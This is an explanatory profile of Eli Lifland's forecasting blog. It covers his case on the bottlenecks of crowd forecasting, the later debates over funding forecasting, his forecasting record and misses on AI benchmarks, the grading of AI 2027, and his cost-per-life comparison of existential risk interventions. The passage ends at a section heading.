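# Foxy Scout: Eli Lifland's blog on forecasting, AI timelines and existential risk

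## The blog and its early case about crowd forecasting (2020 to January 2022)

Foxy Scout is the personal blog of Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster who now works on predictions about artificial intelligence. He began forecasting in March 2020 on Metaculus, a public website that collects probability estimates, and joined two similar platforms, Good Judgment Open and Foretell, a few months later. The blog came out of that hobby. He has linked to it since at least 26 September 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion site for reasoning and AI, where he posts as elifland.

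The blog has its own domain and holds only part of Lifland's writing. Its 2022 posts include a July retrospective on his own forecasts and an August discussion of using AI for alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). That year he also put the post on crowd forecasting on the EA Forum, a set of AI risk forecasts on LessWrong, and a long review of a report on AI catastrophe in a Google document. He was still citing a Foxy Scout page in 2024. His LessWrong posts from 2025 and 2026 link to sites run by the organisations he works with, and none links to the blog.

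According to *Eli Lifland*, a short profile from the AI safety training programme MATS, Lifland is a researcher at the AI Futures Project and advises Sage, which he co-founded and which builds forecasting tools and interactive explainers about AI. He previously worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant. The AI Futures Project is a small research nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. Its first large project was the scenario AI 2027, which Lifland co-wrote. Unlike Foxy Scout, the project's blog is on Substack and published by its staff. Lifland also belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting team he started with Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere, according to the *Samotsvety Forecasting* page on the EA Forum. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good.

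Crowd forecasting means combining many people's probability estimates on a precisely worded question. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, often transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating parts of AI research to far exceeding humans. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

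A forecaster's median date for a milestone is the date by which they give it a 50% chance of happening. The mode is the most likely date, and it can fall years earlier when the forecaster also allows for long delays. A reader objected that AI 2027 used 2027 when Lifland's median at publication was 2031. Lifland replied that a scenario can fairly use the modal year if it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the writers are open about the choice.

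### Three conditions and three bottlenecks

In January 2022 Lifland published "Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting". He felt intuitively that crowd forecasts should help with large decisions, but he could think of few cases where they had. He had in mind decisions that matter to effective altruists: which careers the advice organisation 80,000 Hours should recommend, how the foundation Open Philanthropy should divide its global health grants, whether alignment researchers should prepare for a fast or a slow takeoff, and what the US government could do about pandemics.

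He argued that forecasts can change such a decision only if someone writes a question whose answer bears on it, the forecasts are accurate enough and visibly well reasoned enough to trust, and the decision-makers are willing to use them.

Lifland doubted that the last condition, which many people blame, was the main obstacle within effective altruism, because he had seen organisations ask for crowd forecasts and get back numbers that he, as a forecaster, would not have relied on. His three bottlenecks therefore all concern the supply of forecasts: writing important questions, rewarding time spent on them, and rewarding forecasters for working together. He granted in the comments that the conditions interact, since more organisations would take an interest if there were a clear route from good questions to good forecasts to decisions.

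Lifland's best examples of success came from the pandemic, though he called them only potential successes. Metaculus forecasts of COVID in El Paso were useful to the local government, according to a Forbes article, and a Metaculus tournament supported the Virginia Department of Health. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open forecasts also went to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lifland did not know whether they had any effect there. In the first two cases, a public body had a near-term problem and an obvious use for forecasts.

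The failures he described were better funded. Open Philanthropy and Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress that was perhaps the best-funded effort of its kind, but each question drew only 25 to 35 forecasters. In the round with the longest horizon, most questions had few or no comments. In Lifland's experience, the questions mostly required drawing a trend line and putting a sensible range of uncertainty around it. On at least one question, the crowd failed to adjust fully after new systems set record scores. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had posted questions on animal welfare to guide its own work. Each drew 25 to 45 forecasters, and most of the comments came from Neil Dullaghan, the researcher who had written the questions. Lifland suspected that most of the others skimmed the question and made small adjustments to the existing average. He said that these were one participant's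 impressions, and he had no measure of what either sponsor did with the results.

Part of the trouble was the choice of questions. He thought crowds did best at aggregating existing research. A forecaster can read two long reports on AI timelines, weigh them and settle on a date, but volunteers will not write a new report if a question needs one before anyone can give a coherent first answer. He preferred questions that resolve soon, that a generalist can understand quickly, and that call for judgement because past data are thin or a trend may break. Automatic methods already give a forecast where data are plentiful.

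Lifland used Foretell as an example of how to break a subject too large for one question into smaller ones. The platform belonged to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre, and its questions are now with the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Foretell had worked with interested parties to divide up the future of the relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley, and had put the parts to its forecasters. Lifland expected some parts of any big question to suit a crowd better than others, so he wanted organisations to plan explicitly how they would use the forecasts in their decisions.

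### What the leaderboard rewards

The other two bottlenecks concern incentives, and Lifland used himself as an example. To climb the Metaculus leaderboard, he spent several months forecasting every question due to resolve within the next year and a half and keeping those forecasts updated. Platforms gave roughly equal weight to every question, so an hour spread over many of them earned more points than an hour on one, even if that one was a thousand times as important. On reflection, he thought he should have studied a few important questions in depth, although a serious contribution to one could take hours or days and earn almost no points.

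Competition also discouraged Lifland from sharing his reasoning, because the crowd moved towards his forecasts when he explained them in the comments. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 30% and one forecaster has good reasons for 60%. If she says nothing and the event happens, she gains a large lead over everyone else. If she publishes her reasons and the crowd moves to 50%, the group's forecast improves but she loses most of that lead. Lifland considered himself altruistic and still found himself withholding his reasoning. When forecasters do this, the crowd's forecast is less accurate, and decision-makers who see only a number have little reason to trust it.

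Money does not easily fix this. Prizes can get forecasters to spend more time on important questions, but they also give them more to lose by helping a rival. When the organisers of the AI progress tournament began requiring three comments from each forecaster, most of the comments they got were brief and uninformative.

Lifland suggested addressing the time problem by giving important questions more weight, keeping separate leaderboards by subject, and having clients pay for the forecasts they need. Payment is a rough sign of value, though it leaves out questions whose answers would benefit everyone. He was less keen on recruiting more forecasters, because the pool of very good ones might be small. To encourage sharing, he suggested competing teams, prizes for comments that change other people's forecasts, and a delay of perhaps two weeks before comments become visible. He also suggested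 scoring with Shapley values, a game theory method that divides a joint gain according to what each member adds, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. He presented all of these as undeveloped ideas.

### A near-term test for a long-term disagreement

Lifland suggested a way to base forecasting questions on real disagreements. Suppose one person's median for TAI is 2030 and another's is after 2100. If a crowd were asked to choose between the dates, nobody could check its forecast for years. Lifland proposed that the two people look for a "double crux", a claim on which both their views depend, so that each would change their view if the claim turned out against them. They would then look for the version of that claim that could be checked soonest and turn it into a forecasting question.

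Suppose they find an event that the first person thinks is 80% likely within two years and the second thinks is 20% likely. An onlooker who trusted both equally at the start should favour the first person's worldview by four to one if the event happens, and the second's by the same odds if it doesn't. Until then, the crowd's forecast shows which worldview it finds more believable, on a question concrete enough for generalists to judge.

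The arithmetic works only if the two people's probabilities differ, and questions on which they do have been hard to find. Two years later Lifland wrote that there had been remarkably little success in finding them. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known researchers who disagree about the speed of takeoff, had looked for a bet and found only one somewhat related to their dispute. Later forecasting exercises had the same problem. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together AI specialists and generalist forecasters, found that people's disagreements about AI's impact were not about progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). In a 2025 survey of predictions about AI, people who expected advanced AI before 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on questions one year out. If both groups expect similar results over the next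 year, those results cannot provide much evidence about which group is right.

### The 2024 exchange over Open Philanthropy's programme

Lifland's view had hardened by the time Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made forecasting an official area for grants. Tereick (2024) announced the change that February in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, and said the main aim was to improve high-stakes decisions. Sceptical comments followed, including a long one from Lifland on 8 March. He seems to have kept the same text on Foxy Scout as a page on forecasting interventions, since the numbered points he later cited from that page match the comment.

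He thought most of the foundation's past forecasting grants had been much less valuable than its AI safety grants. He wrote that effective altruists overrated forecasting, while the rest of the world underrated it. The platforms the foundation had funded seemed underwhelming to him for their cost, and he was not sure they were worth their users' time, including his own.

Much of the comment concerned superforecasters, the name the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research project gave to its most accurate participants. Lifland guessed that 30% to 60% of full-time AI safety staff could qualify if they put in the time. Superforecasters earn the title largely on short-term geopolitical questions, and he asked what other kinds of question they are good at. Choosing whether to fund an organisation is in effect forecasting how the grant will turn out, but few people would expect a superforecaster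 to do it better than a grantmaker, and nobody would ask one for the best move in a chess game. Lifland did not know where long-range AI questions fall between geopolitics and chess.

Ozzie Gooen, who builds tools for forecasting, agreed with much of this but defended the field's potential. He thought it unfair to compare forecasting with AI safety, which had had longer to mature, and he wanted funders to back the best projects instead of the typical ones. He also disputed the standard of success, arguing that forecasting, like accounting, seldom produces one large visible decision but steers an organisation better over time. He relied on prediction markets (sites where people bet on outcomes, so that prices work as probabilities) to understand important topics, though he reckoned that at least 95% of the material on Manifold, one such site, was useless. Lifland replied that he would love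 Gooen to be right and would change his mind if he saw a compelling analysis, but Gooen did not supply one in the thread. Their disagreement goes back to the 2022 post, where Lifland had assumed that a few large decisions account for most of forecasting's value and doubted that many small improvements would add up.

Tereick had already answered the earlier sceptics. He conceded that forecasting by human judgement had succeeded less than people might have hoped ten years before, but he thought the case for it was strong in principle. He also saw some effect in practice, because the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had changed some people's beliefs and, as a result, their careers and spending. Only about 1% of the foundation's money went to forecasting.

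Lifland and Tereick disagreed partly about what "forecasting" means. Lifland meant many people each spending a little time on a question, with little incentive to explain their reasoning. Tereick included any work whose reasoning is tightly linked to a numerical forecast. Lifland asked whether that included the long reports on AI risk and timelines that Open Philanthropy had commissioned, some of which took months or years, and he later noted that the programme's scope differed from what he had expected. He made the same distinction when commenting on a draft of *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*, a 2024 essay about FutureSearch, an AI forecasting system. Its thesis, which is close to his third bottleneck, is that forecasters' reasons and models are often more valuable than their final numbers, and that the usual incentives waste them. Lifland agreed with most of it but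 wanted to call such work research, objecting that almost any intellectual task would count as forecasting if it only had to end with a number.

He softened his position within days, saying on 11 March that he had overstated a few things and had probably been too harsh on projects unrelated to AI. After a recorded conversation (Gooen and elifland, 2024, *Is Forecasting a Promising EA Cause Area?*), he listed two of his own arguments as weak. The first was that short AI timelines are a reason to do less forecasting. He now thought this held for subjects other than AI but was unclear for AI itself, where forecasters would have better information and be closer to the decisions. The second compared forecasting with waiting to see what happens, and he now gave more credit to the discipline of thinking ahead.

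### The 2026 dispute over funding

In the 2024 thread, Marcus Abramovitch, then ranked first on Manifold, compared forecasting to a card game that effective altruists enjoy and said he was writing up his case. He published the full argument in 2026 as *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He estimates that effective altruists have spent close to $100 million on forecasting and asks what it achieved, when other causes have got hens out of cages or, through malaria charities, saved some 200,000 lives. He argues that funders who back unlikely projects in the hope of a rare large success should drop the ones that fail, and that forecasting survives because it is fun and has become part of the culture.

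A representative of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting to organisations, corrected the claim that the centre had received millions in grants. He agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had wrongly gone to platforms and research. He argued that applied work had gone unfunded, though his centre had still advised AI companies and a British minister's team.

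The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, gave the longest defence. He wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and US national security officials, but that he could not publish the details. He gave one example that outsiders can check. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament helped inspire an Open Philanthropy call for better AI benchmarks, and the public write-up cites the tournament. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and data publishers, whose influence is also diffuse. He acknowledged that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and that the institute was still trying to identify whom to trust.

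This is better evidence than Lifland had in 2022, but it is still limited. Private influence may be considerable, but outside donors cannot assess it, and the public case concerns one funding call.

Lifland took part in the LessWrong discussion of the post. Two comments there are clearly his, since one links to his 2024 comment as his own and the other links to his personal AI forecast. He agreed with the direction of the criticism if it meant Tetlock's style of forecasting. He said he was more excited by long investigations whose main value lies in new ways of thinking about a problem, which was why he had changed what he worked on. He expected crowd methods to become more useful as advanced AI gets closer, because important questions would be easier to state and there would be more relevant trends to extend. A third comment, by the organiser of yearly surveys of AI predictions, is very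 probably his as well. The surveys are meant to record how fast AI is moving relative to expectations and to find out who predicts it well. The organiser called the decision to run the 2026 edition borderline, although it had taken only 18 hours of his own time to set up.

Another defender argued that forecasting is at least a way to find talented people, and gave Lifland's move from forecasting to AI 2027 as an example. Abramovitch suspected that such people would have done well anyway.

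Several defenders expected AI to change the economics of forecasting, and Lifland had put AI forecasting products at the top of his list in 2024. How good they are depends on the test. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that, as of May, professional forecasters still beat individual AI systems on live questions, by a large margin in each quarter's direct comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* takes the opposite view, based on people who say their systems are beating prediction markets and the stock market by wide margins. Cheap and accurate AI forecasts would largely remove the second of Lifland's bottlenecks, the shortage of forecasters' time, but somebody would still have to write questions whose answers could change a decision.

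## Lifland's forecasting record and the misses on AI progress (July 2022 and after)

Six months after his post on crowd forecasting, Lifland published his own results in "Personal forecasting retrospective: 2020-2022". He had been forecasting for just over two years, on four main platforms and in several tournaments. Most of the results were good, but his weakest tournament results and worst single forecast came from questions about AI, which has since become his main subject.

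### How to read the scores

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to a hundred events and about seventy of them happen, she is well calibrated at that level. Calibration alone is a low standard. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days in a town can say 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated without being able to predict which days will be wet.

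Forecasters also get better Brier scores by telling them apart. On a yes/no question, Good Judgment Open squares the gap between the forecast and the result for each of the two outcomes, then adds the two squares. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.5.

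Lifland's average score was 0.23 over 139 questions, against a median of 0.301 for other forecasters. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who was 87% sure of every answer would average about 0.23, and one who was 82% sure would average about 0.30.

Easy questions produce low scores, so the comparison with the median matters more than the score itself. On Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, a page of members' results, Vidur Kapur's score of 0.276 is worse than Lifland's, but the median on Kapur's questions was 0.372, so he beat the median by a slightly larger proportion than Lifland did. Eight of the eleven teammates with comparable figures had a better ratio of score to median than Lifland. Lifland added that his own lead was somewhat inflated because he sometimes acted on tips from other forecasters and chose questions on which the crowd looked very wrong.

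### Results by platform

Lifland ranked ninth overall on Metaculus, which he attributed to forecasting nearly every question for about a year. Accuracy relative to the crowd is a harder test, and his forecasts were about as accurate as the community's when a question closed. He was pleased with that result but found the comparison hard to interpret. He also mentioned a recently discontinued bonus for final forecasts, which would have given people a reason to come back just before closing.

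Lifland's yes/no forecasts on Metaculus were well calibrated, perhaps slightly underconfident. His numerical forecasts had a clearer fault, which was that the tails of his distributions were too short. For these forecasts, Metaculus reports how much probability the forecaster had put on values more likely than the one that occurred. If the forecaster is well calibrated, only 5% of results should fall in the most surprising 5% of that scale, but more of Lifland's did. He suggested mixing in a very wide distribution with a small weight, to allow for whatever the forecaster hasn't thought of.

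Lifland's best-known result is first place on the overall leaderboard of INFER, formerly called Foretell. His team, Samotsvety, won the team ranking in both the 2020 and 2021 seasons. In 2021 its relative score was −3.259, where lower is better, against −0.889 for the next team. These scores add up over questions, so they reward activity as well as accuracy. Samotsvety's page still listed Lifland first of all time in February 2024, but it is inconsistent about the first season. The team summary puts the team's three members fifth, sixth and seventh, while Lifland's own entry puts him first.

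On Manifold, which uses play money, he turned M$1,000 into M$8,420 in about five months. Some of his largest profits came from moving basketball markets to match real-money betting odds, which took more alertness than foresight. He considered his bet against Carrick Flynn, a candidate in a Democratic primary, his most genuine success.

Lifland did less well in the AI tournaments. He came 70th of 146 in Arising Intelligence, a contest on the paid forecasting platform Hypermind, and 15th in the Forecasting AI Progress tournament, where each question had only a few dozen forecasters. He believed he had made a basic error in at least one round of the second contest by extending a trend in the number of research papers without allowing for seasonal variation.

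### MATH, MMLU and the pandemic

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned the Hypermind questions in August 2021 to forecast the best AI scores on four benchmarks. One of these, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. Another, MATH, consists of competition mathematics problems, and the best system at the time solved 6.9% of them. The crowd expected MATH scores to pass 50% by mid-2025, which surprised Steinhardt.

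In a September 2021 post on his Hypermind forecasts, Lifland called MATH extremely challenging and predicted slower progress than the crowd on every question about the speed of AI. He also thought Steinhardt was deferring to the crowd too much, since anyone could enter the competition.

The first forecasts resolved on 30 June 2022. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the best MATH score was 50.3%, while the crowd had forecast 12.7%. The best MMLU score was 67.5%, against a forecast of 57.1%. Both results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. The MATH result came out on the day the question resolved, so the miss would have looked much smaller if the result had come out a day later. Progress was only slightly faster than forecast on video recognition, and slower than forecast on a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images.

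Commenting on Steinhardt's post, Lifland called his own MATH forecast "quite poor". Hypermind had limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, and he thought there was a 40% chance that without this limit his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had further evidence that Hypermind's interface was not the main problem. He had paid Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026 using a tool without such limits, and the 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

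Lifland blamed two mistakes that applied to both benchmarks. He had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, drew them to the field. He had also given too little weight to how quickly scores had risen on earlier language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, for instance, AI passed human performance in about a year and a half. A commenter on Steinhardt's post added LAMBADA, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter also argued, admitting the benefit of hindsight, that a low score is weak evidence of difficulty when few people have tried to raise it.

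His pandemic forecasts went wrong in a similar way. Lifland did well in some COVID tournaments and won one on vaccines, but after the initial wave he consistently underestimated the later ones. He had assumed that the virus would run out of hosts once enough people were vaccinated or had recovered. He gave too little weight to more transmissible variants, reinfection and vaccine escape. When Metaculus asked when the United States would pass a million deaths, he put his forecast as late as the site allowed and lost 212 points.

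In both cases, a plausible story about the subject (hard problems take a long time, epidemics burn out) outweighed the record of similar cases. To improve his COVID forecasts, Lifland proposed studying past pandemics in more depth and distrusting simple models. For benchmarks, he similarly proposed starting from how quickly AI had beaten earlier ones.

### How far the corrections went

After the MATH result, Lifland moved his median date for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, from 2047 to 2033. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so the revision had cut his error from 22 years to eight. The Metaculus crowd was closer. A reader of Steinhardt's post noted that the crowd's forecast had moved from ten years away to seven, or about 2029. Lifland's forecast erred in the same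 direction as those on MATH and MMLU, although an event arriving before the median does not by itself show that a forecast was bad, since half the probability lies there.

He also moved his median for TAI earlier, though a reader of the retrospective wanted a larger change. The reader argued that the AI forecasts had all erred in the same direction, so people should expect human-level AI sooner as well. Lifland replied that these were only a few data points. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that the community had expected more progress than occurred. MATH and MMLU seemed more relevant to him than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to settle the matter.

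Much of the later evidence favours the reader. In Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the Hypermind crowd's MMLU forecast was again far too low. Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself first, then the AI specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. His ranking included his own forecasts, covered two benchmarks, and used Metaculus forecasts in place of some results not yet known. But *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a broader review, reaches a similar ordering for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says he underestimated progress too.

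The results of the 2025 AI forecasting survey were less one-sided. The survey drew 421 respondents, mostly people early in their careers who expected advanced AI soon, and it measures the accuracy of the crowd around Lifland more than his own. The table gives the main numerical results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
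|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixes to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
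| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents forecast benchmark scores much more accurately than the Hypermind crowd had in 2022. It helped that OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and that the organisers updated the reference figures some weeks after opening it. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast. An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the gap, but Epoch AI estimates that even the faster growth rates many respondents had in mind would have given only about $19 billion starting from the correct figure.

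### Grading AI 2027

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked the numerical predictions for 2025 in its AI 2027 scenario against events and expressed the result as a pace. If a score rises ten points in six months in the scenario but takes a year to do so in reality, the pace is 50%. The project put the overall pace at roughly 65% and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

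The results behind that average varied widely. The scenario's figure for SWE-bench Verified was 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Progress on time horizons (the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate) was at 66% of the pace predicted by the curve the authors originally published, which contained an error. It was at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of their model.

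The authors graded their own predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, and the authors averaged by category, which gave a lower figure than counting all 15 equally would have (a mean pace of 75% or a median of 84%). Some of the qualitative successes count for little, and the authors acknowledged that one passage described things already true when they published. A pace below 100% does little to discredit Lifland personally, since the scenario ran faster than his own median forecast.

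In August 2026, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, with a central figure of about 75%. Part of the change may come from the choice of predictions, because the authors had dropped the mid-2025 benchmarks and the late-2025 computing forecasts from the evaluation. They thought the section on coding automation in early 2026 had held up very well, but the section on mid-2026 had not, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects and the leading American companies had weaker security than in the scenario. They said their biggest predictive error was about public attention to AI, at least on the survey they had chosen to measure it.

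The next surprise was in the other direction, toward faster progress. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this one measure five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The five-month lead is rough, because METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Still, Lifland had again given a very low probability to something that seems to have happened, this time on the subject he now studies full time.

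### From short questions to long ones

Lifland's forecasting record has become a credential for his AI work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes him as a superforecaster ranked first on RAND's forecasting platform. The ranking is correct, but Lifland had said earlier, under Steinhardt's post, that he does not hold the official superforecaster title.

The ranking shows that he can put sensible probabilities on many unfamiliar questions that resolve fairly soon. It is much weaker evidence that he can predict when advanced AI will arrive, partly because an average over many subjects can hide a weakness in one. In the summer of 2022, for example, he was first on INFER but had just missed badly on MATH. Forecasters also get far fewer chances to learn from their mistakes on long-range questions. A good record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead would not show whose dates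 to trust either, since people who expected advanced AI early and those who expected it late scored about equally in the 2025 survey.

Lifland wrote in the retrospective that a more basic difficulty was not knowing how to turn a surprising benchmark score into a new date for advanced AI. He adjusted the date intuitively, according to how surprised he was. This felt "very brittle" because he had no clear account of which abilities were still missing or what would show that they were close. He suspected that very few people had a good enough model to do better. His later work at the AI Futures Project has been largely an attempt to build such a model.

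After AI 2027 came out, a reader urged Lifland to write a new version of the retrospective, arguing that a clearer record would make both him and the scenario more credible. The new version would help most if it scored his AI forecasts separately from the rest.

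## Two arguments about existential risk: future people and Carlsmith's estimate (August and September 2022)

A month after the retrospective, Lifland considered whether existential risk deserves priority if only people alive today count, and how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. He came to think the AI risk was very high, but he doubted that reducing it was clearly the best choice for a donor who counts only present lives.

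### The price of a present life

Several writers on the EA Forum had argued in 2022 that people could be persuaded to work on existential risk without any appeal to longtermism. In *Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten wrote that arguing for the equal worth of future people is an inefficient way to worry someone about a danger that may soon kill everyone they know. Lifland accepted this as advice on presentation, but he was suspicious of the stronger claim, made in some posts and implied in others, that existential risk would remain the priority even for someone who gave future people no weight. It seemed too convenient to him that two such different moral views would recommend the same work.

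He tested the claim in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, which he published on the EA Forum on 14 August 2022. He set the value of future people to zero and estimated how much different interventions cost per present life saved, or per equivalent gain in animal welfare.

For AI, he started from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would cut the risk by 1%. The estimate didn't give a duration, so he assumed 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. He took the risk, 10% this century, from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Cutting a 10% risk by 1% lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which would save an average of 8 million lives in a world of 8 billion people. Dividing $3 billion by 8 million gives $375 a life. He calculated the other figures similarly.

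| Intervention | Calculation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| AI existential risk | $3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 1% × 10%) | $375 |
| Animal welfare | a tenth of the global health figure | $450 |
| Biological existential risk | $250 billion ÷ (8 billion × 1% × 3%) = $104,167, then cut about a hundredfold | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion ÷ (5 billion × 1% × 40%) | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as bed nets | estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell | $4,500 |

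Work on AI risk is twelve times cheaper than bed nets by this calculation. A gap that large would be enough to choose between two bed net charities, but Lifland called the causes approximately equal. He explained in a footnote that he meant within one or two orders of magnitude, a factor of 10 to 100, because so many of the inputs were fragile.

These figures were fragile. For the biological row, the source called its own $250 billion estimate conservative, so Lifland allowed for the true cost being 10 to 100 times lower and used the lowest figure in that range. He justified this partly because the same work would also prevent smaller pandemics. For the AI row, he wasn't sure whether 80,000 Hours meant reducing the risk by 1% or by one percentage point. He assumed 1%, but one percentage point would lower the cost to $37.50.

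The nuclear row is inconsistent with the biological one. Lifland had found no estimate of what it costs to reduce the risk of nuclear war, so he assumed it was as tractable as biological risk and used $25 billion for a 1% reduction. But his final biological figure of $1,000 a life implies only about $2.4 billion for a 1% reduction. With that number, preventing nuclear war costs about $120 a life and becomes the cheapest item in the table. With $25 billion in both rows, nuclear war stays at $1,250 a life and biological risk rises to about $10,400. With the same figure in both rows, reducing nuclear risk is more than eight times cheaper per life than reducing biological risk, because Lifland thought nuclear war was much more likely.

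Correcting the slip strengthens his argument. He had worried that someone who ignores future people would put too much into preventing catastrophes that kill billions but leave survivors to rebuild. He assumes full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people but usually not end civilisation, and it ranks above both existential risks in the corrected table if the lower cost figure is right. The ranking depends on a guess that nuclear and biological risks are equally tractable.

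### Objections to the comparison

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed with the conclusion but thought the table left out diminishing returns. He wrote that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk might do a lot of good, but the world would probably spend tens of billions over the following decades, and a new donation would come on top of that. He guessed that the returns on such a donation would be 10 to 100 times lower, enough for a donor who cares only about the present to prefer bed nets. Lifland wasn't sure that even the first billion was so well spent. AI safety had no settled research programme, and he thought it unclear whether past efforts, apart from building the field, had done more good than harm.

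Todd also thought moderate concern for future generations, without full longtermism, was enough reason to put existential risk first. Lifland agreed, though he thought full longtermism might help people who are unsure how long the future will be.

Alexander questioned whether the exercise was relevant to any decision. He argued that ordinary people choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages would not consult a table. Effective altruists didn't follow the near-term calculation either, since they spent more on global health than on animals and AI combined. A consistent calculation would also have to count the end of all animal suffering as an effect of extinction. His own view rested on a simpler intuition that extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths".

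Lifland replied that he was thinking of people who might devote a career to the subject. They are likely to care about the philosophical argument, and he thought it somewhat dishonest to tell them that present lives settle the matter if that isn't true. He would object less if the pitch included Alexander's intuition about extinction, which the original post had left out. This seems logically right to me, because someone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths it involves is already counting something beyond the people now alive.

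Alexander returned to the exchange in his *Book Review* of *What We Owe the Future*, a case for longtermism by the philosopher William MacAskill. He pointed out that AI still came first in Lifland's table and that the only cause close to it, animal welfare, would not persuade people who don't care about animals. But the order of the top two rows means little when they are $75 apart. The animal figure is also the least stable of the figures. One commenter, who gave a chicken twice the moral weight of a human, estimated that chicken welfare campaigns were 10,000 times as valuable as GiveWell's charities, while Lifland had assumed ten times.

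Lifland's table also had a row for existential risk in general, at $125 to $1,250 a life. He derived this range from a proposal by Linch Zhang, another forum writer, for a fund that would lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for every $100 million to $1 billion spent. A commenter, very probably the user jtm, objected that Zhang's figure was a funding bar, not an estimate. If GiveWell announced that it would fund anything that saved a life for $500, that wouldn't show that such charities exist.

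Zhang replied that he had based the bar on how much money longtermist donors had to allocate, and that most of his numbers came from an afternoon of fairly clear thinking. He didn't think Lifland's use of them was clearly wrong, but suggested a moderate penalty because some of the projects he had in mind, such as refuges, would help civilisation recover without saving most people alive at the time. Lifland added a note about the penalty, but this doesn't answer the main objection, and the row is best ignored. Better numbers would be hard to get. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which reviews ways of setting such a bar, rates randomised trials as impossible and direct estimates of risk reduction as feasible only with effort.

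Another commenter noticed that the table counts 8 billion present people as if they would all still be alive when a disaster struck. Anyone alive in 2022 who is still alive in 2090 will be in their late sixties or older, so a catastrophe then would take far fewer years of life from the people who matter on this view. Correcting for this makes existential risk work look worse, which supports Lifland's thesis. The correction also affects animal welfare work, since farmed chickens live from 40 days to two years and most reforms benefit birds that have not yet hatched.

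The calculations show that nobody had a reliable enough estimate to put existential risk far ahead when counting only present lives. That is enough to justify the "may" in Lifland's title, but it doesn't show that the causes are equally good.

### Carlsmith's six premises

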